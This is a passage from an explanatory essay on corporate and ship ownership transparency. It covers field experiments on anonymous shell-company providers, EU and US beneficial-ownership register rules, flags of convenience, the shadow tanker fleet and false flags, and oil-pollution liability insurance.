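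The second request is useless if company B's provider never asked who its customer was. One provider told researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given". The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets rules against money laundering, are supposed to prevent this. More than 180 countries have committed to these standards, which require them to make sure the authorities can find out who owns a company. In 2012 Jersey's was the only company register known to hold owners' names, so in practice the rule depended on providers asking their customers for identification.

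### Posing as customers

Starting around 2010, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how often providers did ask by posing as 21 invented consultants and sending 7,456 emails to 3,771 providers in 181 countries. Many countries do not license providers, so no complete list existed. The researchers instead searched Google for phrases such as "company formation" for every country, and nearly half of the providers they found were American.

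In each email, the researchers posed as a consultant who wanted a company so he could limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked about the price and, in almost every version, which identity documents he would need. The researchers wrote again if they had no reply after about a week, and asked a further question if a reply did not mention documents. They never bought a company.

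They varied the other details and assigned the versions to providers at random, as in a drug trial. Findley and colleagues describe the main versions in a 2012 report on the experiment:

- The baseline customer came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand.
- The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and advised on government procurement.
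- The terrorism-risk customer came from Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- Other customers mentioned the FATF's rules, mentioned penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Some emails to American providers said that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforced the rules.

About 61 per cent of the emails went unanswered. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, give totals for 7,146 approaches, which imply the following breakdown of the replies:

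| Provider's reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Refused the business | 27% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 25% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 26% |
| Asked for no identification | 22% |

Only the certified documents met the international standard, so 48 per cent of replies fell short of it. Providers that did not reply might have been cautiously turning down a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers sent them a harmless note asking whether they were still in business. More than nine in ten ignored that too, so most were probably not screening anyone.

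The experiment measured offers rather than sales, so 22 per cent may be too high: some providers that asked for no identification by email might have wanted a passport before handing over the company. But a provider could also fully meet the standard by collecting the certified passport of a paid stand-in.

### Why tax havens did better

Findley and colleagues' "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of providers a customer would have to email to get one offer that required no identification. They calculated it by dividing one by the share of all emails, including unanswered ones, that produced such an offer. If 5 per cent of emails produce one, the count is 20.

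The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries. The 2022 paper gives a figure of around 10 for rich countries, perhaps because it includes the large American sample. By either figure, an anonymous company was much easier to get in a rich country than in a tax haven. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one.

American providers seldom replied, but 41.5 per cent of those that did asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 in the American sample asked for notarised documents. Firms that specialised in forming companies were laxer than law firms, and only Kenya's providers were laxer than these specialists.

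Cost does not seem to explain this, since providers in poorer countries did better than those in rich ones. Political pressure is a more likely reason. The FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, consisted mostly of tax havens, which then tightened their laws. The United States had helped write the international rules but did not license its own providers. Several countries that did regulate providers had nearly perfect records.

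A country's laws are still only a rough guide to what its providers do. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared providers' behaviour with a score for each country's financial laws in 2010, and the score accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation between countries. Sharman reports almost no match between providers' behaviour and the FATF's ratings.

### Why warnings changed so little

The table shows the share of all emails, including unanswered ones, that led to each result.

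| Customer's email | No ID required, international | Certified ID required, international | No ID required, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Cited FATF rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 9.8% |
| Cited legal penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | not sent |
| Cited IRS enforcement | not sent | not sent | 7.6% |
| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | not sent |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
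| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 5.8% |

Reminding providers of the rules had no clear effect on how many offered anonymous companies, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Providers earn a fee on each sale, while other people suffer the harm if a customer turns out to be a criminal. The FATF does not fine individual firms, but the IRS can take action against American businesses, and mentioning it did reduce the number of anonymous offers. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a later article on the same research, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) found that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law. This is also consistent with providers responding to the threat of enforcement, if those firms had more reason to expect it.

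The corruption-risk customer got fewer replies than the baseline customer, but was just as likely to be offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues suspect that careful providers stop replying when a customer looks suspicious, while careless ones carry on. They also suggest that a corrupt customer may even encourage some of the careless ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Requests for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 15.2 per cent of all emails, mostly because fewer providers replied. Among those that replied, the share asking for it barely changed, from 34 to 33 per cent.

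Providers were generally warier of the terrorism-risk customer, but one offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25. Another suspected that the company would be a front for terrorism, then said it would not consider the work for less than $5,000 a month.

Offering more money made providers less likely to ask for certified documents. But the share that offered to set up a company without any identification fell, though this could have been chance.

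Habit may matter as well as money. The 2022 paper quotes the FATF's president at the time, who complained that most compliance staff take "a basic tick-box approach". A provider that works this way would treat a suspicious customer, such as one who advises on procurement in Uzbekistan, like any other. Whether that customer had to show a passport would then depend mainly on which provider they emailed.

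The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 emails. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The second list of providers was different, so the apparent decline in checking may not be real. But the results showed no sign of improvement, even though several governments had set up public ownership registers in the meantime.

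### The EU closes its registers to the public

In 2018 the EU required its member states to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of companies. Luxembourg set up such a register in 2019. Challenges to it from a person known as WM and a company called Sovim reached the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the requirement for general public access on 22 November 2022.

The court based its judgment in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022) on the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data. It accepted that preventing money laundering could justify some intrusion on these rights. But open access let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances, and the owner could not control what happened to the information once strangers had copied it. According to its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the court concluded that this intrusion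 was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate to its aim.

An earlier EU law had given access only to people with a "legitimate interest". The European Commission argued that this phrase was hard to define, but the court did not think this difficulty justified opening the register to everyone. It also said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. Zigo, a legal scholar in Bratislava, calls the response to the ruling immense. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the countries that quickly ended public access.

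In May 2024, the EU wrote the court's approach into Directive 2024/1640. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups qualify for access if their work is connected with preventing money laundering and related crimes. People about to do business with a company also qualify if they want to rule out links to these crimes. Others can make their case individually. Registers normally have 12 working days to respond, and member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

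Someone cheated by a fake shop could probably connect their request to money laundering, since the shop's owner has to hide the proceeds. Someone who is owed money or whose website was damaged might find that connection harder to make.

Like redaction for domain holders, restricted access protects lawful owners from stalkers and fraudsters, but it makes some kinds of research harder. Global Witness could find Britain's ownership loops because it could download the whole register. A journalist who must ask about companies one at a time would need to suspect a loop before finding it. The police lost much less than outsiders because they did not depend on public access.

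### The United States stops collecting most owners' names

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, created a register of beneficial owners for the authorities rather than the public. Companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, and attach an image of each owner's identity document. The rules took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. Most had a year to file, but shortly before the deadline a federal court in Texas blocked the law nationwide.

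A new administration was in office by the time the courts lifted the nationwide blocks in February 2025. On 26 March it exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to file. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) puts their number at about 20,000, with around 5,000 more each year. The exemption cut the number of companies that had to report by more than 99.9 per cent.

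The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) explain that foreign companies don't have to report American owners either, so a foreign company owned entirely by Americans reports no owners. FinCEN also plans to delete the information it already holds about American companies and individuals.

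Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that the exemption remains in force for now and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records. If the states win after the records are deleted, FinCEN would have to collect the information again.

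The Treasury's main argument for the exemption is cost. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would take $21.7 billion worth of work in the first year, and it expects the exemption to save about $9 billion a year. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the exemption a victory for small businesses and says it does not compromise national security.

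The burden on each company was much smaller than these totals suggest. The $9 billion divided among 32 million companies is about $280 each a year. FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple ownership structure would need 90 minutes and about $82 worth of work for its first report. A company with a complicated structure might need nearly 11 hours and $2,600, but investigators also need the most help with these companies. By the end of 2024, companies had already spent about 40 per cent of the expected first-year cost, which they could not recover through the exemption.

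Nobody has a good estimate of the benefits. FinCEN acknowledged that it had not yet been able to measure the value of the information it would lose. The states argue that the police need it to trace dirty money and stolen assets. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), the exemption leaves the act nearly useless. The Treasury replies that banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them. That requirement helps when a company opens an American bank account, but FinCEN has said it must revise the requirement too.

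The Treasury kept the reporting duty for foreign companies because it considers them riskier, citing an FATF study in which most cases involving shell companies included a foreign one. But the exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A Russian who registers a Cyprus company in Delaware has to report its foreign owners, but one who forms a new Delaware company does not. Anyone who wants to hide ownership will form the new company, so the remaining filings are likely to come mostly from people with little to hide. The cost argument would have been stronger if the Treasury had exempted only American companies with American owners.

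European registers still collect owners' names but let fewer people read them. The US register was already closed to the public, so the new US rule added little privacy in that respect. Instead, it reduced the number of owners whose names are collected, and courts can't get the missing names from the register.

### The least careful provider

Suppose a customer emails 30 providers, each with a 10 per cent chance of offering a company without asking for identification, as in the 2020–21 experiment. If their answers are independent, the chance of at least one such offer is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If regulators halve each provider's chance to 5 per cent, the customer's chance falls to 79 per cent, but emailing about 32 more providers brings it back to 96 per cent.

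Licensing can do better than this within one country, as the nearly perfect track records of some regulated places show. A provider that could lose its licence has a reason to refuse business. But a customer who is refused in Jersey can try a provider in Nevada, much as spammers moved from .cn to .ru. Customers rarely need a company from one particular country, unless a bank or business partner insists.

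Banks could make a company from a careless provider much less useful by refusing to open an account for it. This would work only if banks were more careful than the providers, which is doubtful. When the same researchers asked banks for corporate accounts in a companion experiment, the banks were also remarkably insensitive to a customer's risk.

When a government relies on intermediaries to check owners, its checks are only as strong as those of the least careful provider a customer can reach. Raising the average standard barely inconveniences that customer as long as one careless provider still sells companies that banks and trading partners accept.

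## Ships: flags of convenience and false flags

A shipowner can choose among national registries much as the buyer of a shell company chooses among providers. But a ship has to enter ports to earn money, and ports can inspect it regardless of the registry's assessment. Since the 1980s, these inspections have kept many ships in decent condition even when their registries took little interest. Since 2022, however, owners have used hundreds of old tankers in trades that rarely bring them near ports with strict inspections, and some of these owners no longer use a real registry.

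### What a flag does in law

A ship's flag shows which country has registered it. On the high seas that country, the flag state, normally has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship. So a French warship generally can't stop a Panamanian freighter there because it suspects the lifeboats are rotten.

In return, the flag state has duties. In *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, explains the two main rules, both from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 91 lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Article 94 requires the state to effectively control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters.

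The convention does not define a genuine link. *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025) traces the phrase to a 1956 draft by the UN's International Law Commission. A common proposal was that people or firms based in the flag state should own most of the ship, but national rules varied so much that the commission left the term undefined. The draft did make other states' duty to recognise a ship's nationality depend on the link, but governments removed that condition in 1958, leaving no stated consequence for a ship without one.

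### The *Saiga* case

In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast. According to *ITLOS Flags its Intent* (2001), the ship had Cypriot owners, Scottish managers and a Swiss charterer, and flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea prosecuted the master and confiscated the cargo. Saint Vincent took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's flag, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator.

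The tribunal rejected this argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). In its view, the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, not to give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A state that believes a flag state is failing to control a ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, if appropriate, act. The tribunal also found that Guinea had not produced enough evidence that the link was missing.

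In the same judgment, the tribunal treated the ship, everything on it and everyone involved in its operation as one unit linked to the flag state, whatever their nationalities. A container ship may carry a crew from several countries and cargo belonging to people from dozens more. The tribunal thought it would cause undue hardship if each person had to seek protection from their own government. Because the ship has a flag, they can all turn to one government, and outsiders with a complaint about the ship can address that same government.

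A complaint about a careless flag state goes to that same state. A 1986 UN treaty was meant to fix this weakness by setting standards for registration, including the genuine link, ownership and management. It needed 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect. By March 2020 only 15 had joined, including Liberia but not Panama or the Marshall Islands. There is still no binding international framework for how a state registers ships.

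### Why owners register abroad

Some countries run closed registries, which accept only ships whose owners or crew have a tie to the country, while others run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships. After the Second World War, Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted shipowners by offering lower taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions feared that nobody would enforce safety and labour standards on these ships, and critics came to call the arrangement a flag of convenience.

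Open registries hold more than 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, according to UN figures from 2024 that Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites. The largest are those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Both the ship's owner and the registry's operator may have little connection to the flag country. The owner on paper is often a shell company, and LISCR, which operates Liberia's registry, gives an address in Dulles, Virginia, on its *LEG 113 Meeting Summary* (2026).

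Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that even a small flag state is able to control its ships, so what matters is whether it is willing to. A registry today can manage with a few offices in shipping centres and the threat of removing bad ships from the register. It can leave technical inspections to classification societies, private bodies that check ships against international rules. Lawyers once worried about open registries because they assumed a state needed ports, a navy and consuls around the world to control its ships, but he thinks that worry has largely faded.

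*Flags of Convenience*, a 1978 article in the McGill Law Journal, already treated the genuine link as less important than making every ship meet minimum standards, whoever owned it and wherever it was registered. Governments have mostly taken this approach, helped by two fixes to the system: a permanent number for each ship and inspections in port.

### A number that stays with the hull

A ship keeps its IMO number for life, though its owner can repaint its name in an afternoon and change its flag within days. An international safety treaty requires most large ships to have a number, but some ships get none because of their size or type. The data company S&P Global manages the scheme for the IMO, which has a second set of numbers for shipping companies and registered owners.

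An IMO number has seven digits, and the last is a check digit for catching typing errors. Multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and adding the results must give a total that ends in the seventh digit. For 9074729, the sum is 63 + 0 + 35 + 16 + 21 + 4 = 139, which ends in 9. Anyone can work out a number that passes this test, so an IMO number identifies a ship but does not prove its identity.

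A port inspector can use a ship's IMO number to connect its current name to its earlier names, flags and detentions. Ships also carry a running record of their past flags, owners and managers. An owner therefore can't shed a bad reputation just by changing the flag. The number is much less useful for identifying the owner, because the company behind the ship may be a shell.

### Inspections in port

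A ship that enters a port comes under that country's laws. Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships and check them against international rules on safety, pollution and working conditions. One strict port would mostly drive ships to its neighbours, so the maritime authorities of Europe and Canada work together under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). They share their inspection results, so inspectors in Antwerp can see that a ship failed in Rotterdam.

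The Paris MoU gives each ship a risk profile based on the ship's type and age, the records of its flag, its classification society and the company that runs it, and what inspectors found on earlier visits. High-risk ships face an inspection about every six months, while low-risk ships may go two or three years without one.

If a ship or its crew falls seriously short of required standards, inspectors detain the ship until it can sail safely. A ship that is detained several times, or that leaves port in defiance of a detention, can be banned from every port in the region. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non compliance* lists 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans for 2025. Paris MoU (2026) reports that the detention rate rose from 4.03 per cent in 2024 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and that bans increased after several low years.

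Asia-Pacific countries have a similar agreement, the Tokyo MoU. Its members detained 1,255 ships in 2025, and 3.53 per cent of their inspections ended in detention, according to World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. They inspected about two thirds of the roughly 30,000 ships operating in the region, many of them more than once, so a ship that trades there can normally expect to be inspected eventually.

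Detention works even if nobody knows who owns the ship. A tanker is worth millions of dollars and earns nothing while it is detained, so whoever controls it has a strong reason to pay for the repairs.

### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists based on their detentions over three years, leaving out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. The lists allow for chance, since a simple detention rate would be unfair to small fleets, where two or three bad ships could ruin a flag's average.

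The published limits fit a standard statistical test that starts from a benchmark detention rate of 7 per cent. For a flag with N inspections, the black list begins above this number of detentions:

limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

The first term is the number of detentions expected at the benchmark rate. The 0.5 is a rounding correction, and the last term is the allowance for chance. A flag whose true detention rate was 7 per cent would exceed the limit about one time in twenty. Inspectors boarded ships under Cameroon's flag 138 times between 2023 and 2025 and detained them 44 times. The limit was 9.7 + 0.5 + 4.9, or about 15. A flag gets onto the white list by staying below a second limit, which subtracts the last two terms instead of adding them.

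These are some of the results that Paris MoU has applied since July 2026:

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions | Detention rate | Black-list limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% | 15 |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% | 21 |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% | 25 |
| Viet Nam | 44 | 9 | 20% | 6 |
| Vanuatu | 339 | 48 | 14% | 32 |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 12% | 46 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 245 | 19 | 8% | 24 |

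Saint Vincent, the *Saiga*'s flag, is on the grey list, and the other six are on the black list. Viet Nam's detention rate is well above Vanuatu's, but the Paris MoU scores the two as almost equally risky because Viet Nam's rate is based on only 44 inspections.

A flag's place on these lists affects the risk profile of each of its ships, as IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU* notes. An owner who picks a flag with a poor record can expect more inspections and delays. Port inspections therefore give registries that want to keep their better customers a reason to turn bad ships away, which the genuine link requirement never did.

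Open registries differ widely as a result, so whether a registry is open is a poor guide to whether it is lax. Cyprus has an open registry, and its flag is on the white lists of the Paris and Tokyo agreements, according to Maritime Cyprus' *Cyprus Fleet Port State Control Performance 2023* (2026). Cavalcanti de Mello Filho describes Liberia and the Marshall Islands as respected registries despite their limited resources at home. Palau and Comoros also accept foreign owners, but both are on the black list.

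The ranking covers only ships that visit the region's ports. A flag whose worst ships avoid those ports ranks better than it should, and a flag with fewer than 30 visits in three years does not appear.

### The shadow fleet

At the end of 2022, Western governments barred their shipping and insurance firms from handling Russian crude oil sold above a set price. Much of the trade moved to what journalists call the shadow fleet, ageing tankers with obscure owners that carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela, mostly without mainstream insurance. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that about 600 such tankers exist, roughly 17 per cent of the world's tanker fleet, and that they have been involved in more than 50 incidents.

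A shadow tanker can load at a Russian terminal, pass its cargo to another ship at sea or deliver it to a country that has not joined the sanctions, and sail back empty. Its owner doesn't need European ports, so the threat of detention or a ban there has little effect. These ships typically keep out of other countries' ports and inland waters to avoid being detained.

At first many of them used the big open registries. Under pressure from governments, some of these registries removed or refused them, and in August 2025 Panama promised to stop registering tankers more than 15 years old. The owners moved to less established flags. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List coined the term "flags of deceit" for states that knowingly help the fleet operate. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho lists Gabon, Comoros, Cameroon and the Cook Islands as present or past candidates, though he concedes that a registry's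 intent is hard to prove.

### How owners disguise a ship

The simplest method is to keep changing flags. When a registry starts asking questions or removes the ship, the owner applies to another. Anyone can trace these moves by looking up the ship's IMO number, but the new registry has to check it. Some registries also grant provisional papers before they have proof that the previous registry has deleted the ship.

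An owner who runs out of willing registries can buy papers from a fake one. Fraudsters set up a website that looks like a government's maritime office and sell certificates in that country's name. The Lloyd's List investigation *Massive fraudulent flag operation linking over 20 separate fake sites uncovered* connected 21 false registries and crew-certification bodies to a single operation, which had created at least 50 sites. In early 2026, the countries reporting such fraud included Botswana, Mali and Zimbabwe, none of which has a coast. Some buyers may have been fooled, but the owner of a sanctioned tanker who buys Malian papers online probably knows they are fake.

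The Netherlands reported fake registries for three Caribbean islands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten. Infomarine's copy of the Lloyd's List article *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* explains that only Curaçao has an international registry. Its fleet has fewer than 20 ships and no tankers. So anyone who asked the Dutch government about a tanker flying Sint Maarten's flag would have learned at once that the flag was false. Other ships keep flying the flag of a real registry after it has expelled them.

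Ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio, through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so that others can avoid hitting them. The signal includes a nine-digit number whose first three digits stand for the flag state. The crew can change what the system transmits, so a tanker can give a false flag, or a position off Oman while it loads in Iran, and someone who checks only the signal will see nothing wrong.

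Some crews disguise their ship by taking over the identity of a scrapped one. Nobody reissues IMO numbers, so no legitimate ship with the same number can appear elsewhere and expose the fraud. A closer check can still reveal it if, for example, the hull is 20 metres too short or the database lists the original ship as scrapped. Other crews hide their ship's IMO number. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, complained of ships doing this in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Urges Member States to Crack Down on False-Flag Ships* (2026).

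### Counting false flags

The IMO marks ships with false flags in a public database, and the number of ships marked has grown more than fivefold in under four years. The first two counts below come from Lloyd's List and the others from Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

| Date | Ships listed under a false flag |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 110 |
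| January 2025 | 223 |
| April 2026 | 529 |
| November 2026 | 587 |

A ship enters this list only after the country whose flag it claims confirms that it is not legally registered there (S&P Global, *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance*, 2025), and it leaves the list once it finds a real registry. The count therefore misses ships whose supposed flag state has not noticed them or has not replied. When the count stood at 306, Lloyd's List considered it a vast underestimate. Some of the later growth probably comes from better reporting, since nearly 40 countries have now told the IMO that their flags are being misused.

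The database covers more than 200,000 active ships, according to IMO, so fewer than 0.3 per cent have a confirmed false flag. As with domain names, false entries are concentrated where the harm is, and the share is far higher in the shadow fleet. Lloyd's List's *Flag states rush to flush out fake registries* estimated in early 2026 that false flags made up at least 20 per cent of the shadow-fleet tonnage that had broadcast a signal that year.

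Owners take the risk because so much money is at stake. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* cites a finding by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, that 113 shadow vessels sailed under a false flag at some point between January and September 2025. They carried oil worth $5.4 billion, or about $48 million per ship.

### Boardings and the move to Russia's flag

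An owner who buys fake papers to fly a false flag gives up the protection that even registration in Comoros could have provided. If no country has registered a ship, the ship is stateless, and no government can object on its behalf. Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board any vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality.

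European governments began acting against ships flying false flags. *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reports that authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European waters in the first half of 2026. French troops boarded the *Tagor* in the Mediterranean in May, and British forces seized the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in June. British authorities are trying to prove that the *Smyrtos*'s claimed Cameroonian registration was false. On 1 December, an EU naval force stopped the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed from its documents that it was stateless. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) describes this as the force's first boarding to verify a flag. France and Britain called a meeting of allies for 4 December to consider further action.

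The boardings seem to have reduced the use of false flags in the Russian trade. CREA counted 101 shadow vessels with false flags in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026. The maritime data firm Windward found that no falsely flagged tanker loaded Russian oil in the two months before early September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026). Other pressures were also growing, including a US campaign against tankers the previous winter, but a drop to zero so soon after the *Smyrtos* seizure is hard to explain by anything except fear of being seized next.

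Many of the tankers moved to a real registry, Russia's. CREA counted 107 that had done so since the start of 2025, most of them already under sanctions (The Insider, *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian*, 2026). In September 2026, 50 shadow tankers delivered Russian oil under the Russian flag, up from 22 a year earlier, and they carried 36 per cent of the fleet's deliveries (FleetLeaks, *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag*, 2026). Russia is now speeding up registration, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*.

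In terms of the five links, the boardings improved accuracy but did little for reach. A tanker that once claimed a made-up flag now has an accurate entry in a real registry, and anyone can see which state is responsible for it. But that state wants the oil delivered and has begun to escort some of the tankers with warships, so a European navy that wants to board one has to weigh the risk of a fight. Sanctioned shadow tankers still carried 67 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude in September.

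Outside the Russian trade, false flags appear to be spreading. The IMO's list kept growing between April and November. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) reports that Kpler, another data firm, counted 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025. The article also cites a Windward count of 278 Iran-linked ships that used false identities between early August and early November. These ships were 26 years old on average and most often claimed Nicaragua's flag. Some of them may have left the Russian trade, but none of the counts tracks individual ships from one trade to the other.

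Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that when a ship's registration is real but its flag state ignores its misconduct, other states should be free to refuse to recognise the flag. His reason is that a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction comes with a duty to control its ships. The *Saiga* judgment is an obvious obstacle. He replies that the tribunal confused declaring a registration invalid with declining to honour it. The argument is attractive as applied to Comoros, but any government could use it. Russia, for example, might start boarding Liberian ships after deciding that Liberia was unwilling to control them.

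### What registries and the IMO have done

Some flag states have removed suspect ships from their registries. The Gambia removed 72 after it discovered forged paperwork, according to AIS Vessel Tracker's *IMO identifies 529 vessels flying false flags as registry fraud surges*, a post on a tracking company's blog. The IMO asks governments to name the offices that may register ships for them and publishes these contact points so that a port or insurer can tell a real registry from a fake one.

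In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee approved *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), which advise a registry to take these steps, among others:

- Check the owner's company papers, its directors and shareholders, and people's passports or information on beneficial owners.
- Demand proof that the previous registry has deleted the ship before registering it permanently.
- Compare the IMO number with the ship's builder, year of construction and dimensions, which should catch a borrowed identity.
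- Let anyone confirm a certificate on an official website in real time.
- Notify the manager of the IMO number scheme when it removes a ship for fraud or breaking the rules.

The online check may do the most good, because the answer comes from the registry rather than from a document the ship supplies. A fake registry can offer an online check too, so the person checking has to find the registry through the IMO's list of contact points, not through the web address printed on the certificate.

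The guidelines are voluntary, so registries that were already careful will probably adopt them, while those that make their money from the shadow fleet have little reason to. David Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation, quoted in Chambers's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*, argues that shipping companies and flag states both profit from the confusion. His federation has campaigned against flags of convenience for decades, and his charge is truer of Cameroon than of Cyprus, but it does explain why advice to registries has achieved less than outside pressure.

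### The places a ship needs to enter

Most of that pressure has come from relying parties, the people who decide how to treat a ship based on its registration. Ports applied the most, and others now have reasons to check too. Firms that sell fuel to ships used to accept a certificate of registry as part of their sanctions checks. Ship & Bunker reports that they can no longer trust it, and they risk sanctions themselves if they supply a sanctioned ship.

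How much a port can demand of a shipowner depends on how much the owner needs access to it. Suppose a tanker earns $10 million a year and proper maintenance costs $1 million. If 60 per cent of its income comes from voyages to ports in the Paris MoU region, a ban would cost the owner $6 million a year, so the maintenance is worth paying for. If the share is 5 per cent, a ban would cost only $500,000, and the owner saves money by skipping the maintenance. The shadow fleet's owners are plainly in the second position, with little income to lose from a ban.

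The straits are harder to avoid than the ports. A tanker from Russia's Baltic terminals has to pass Denmark, and the short route south is through the English Channel, so European navies could put pressure on ships that European port inspectors never saw. International law let the navies apply full pressure only to ships without a genuine flag, so owners obtained genuine flags for their ships.

Much of the control over ships has thus moved from registries to the places ships need to enter. This works well for a freighter that calls at Rotterdam every month, under almost any flag, but it weakens once an owner can find a loading port, a route and a buyer without facing checks.

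## Oil tankers: a liable owner and compulsory insurance

A tanker can spill oil on any coast it passes, even if it never enters a port with strict rules. People on that coast need someone to pay for the damage, but the ship's owner, manager, charterer and flag state may be in four different countries. A treaty adopted in 1969 makes the registered owner liable, so victims don't have to work out who was at fault. The owner must also carry insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer even if the owner has disappeared.

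### One liable owner

The International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage took its present form in 1992, and the current text is in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). The convention makes the owner listed in the ship's registry strictly liable. A fishing village, for example, has to show that oil from the ship caused its losses, but not that anyone was careless.

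The owner escapes liability only by proving one of these exceptions:

- The damage resulted from war or from an exceptional and unavoidable natural event.
- A third party caused all of it on purpose.
- A government caused all of it by neglecting lighthouses or other navigational aids.

The owner may also owe less, or nothing, to a victim who helped cause the damage.

Under the convention, victims can't sue the ship's crew, pilot, manager or operator, or the charterer that hired it, unless that person caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. Lawyers call this channelling. It means that several companies don't each have to insure the same risk. The drawback is that a manager or charterer may have had more influence over the ship's condition than the registered owner. The owner can still try to recover money from them under national law (IOPC Funds,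 2025).

### The insurance certificate

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, or a similar guarantee, up to the owner's liability limit. A government confirms that the cover exists and issues a certificate naming the ship, the owner, the insurer and the expiry date. The ship carries the certificate, and the registry keeps a copy. Every country in the convention must make sure that loaded tankers entering or leaving its ports are insured, wherever they are registered.

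An insurer facing a direct claim can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt or has been wound up. It also can't use most of the defences it might have against the owner, such as an unpaid premium. It can refuse if the owner deliberately caused the damage. Cancelling a policy early normally requires three months' notice to the authorities, so an owner can't buy cover, collect the certificate and cancel the next day.

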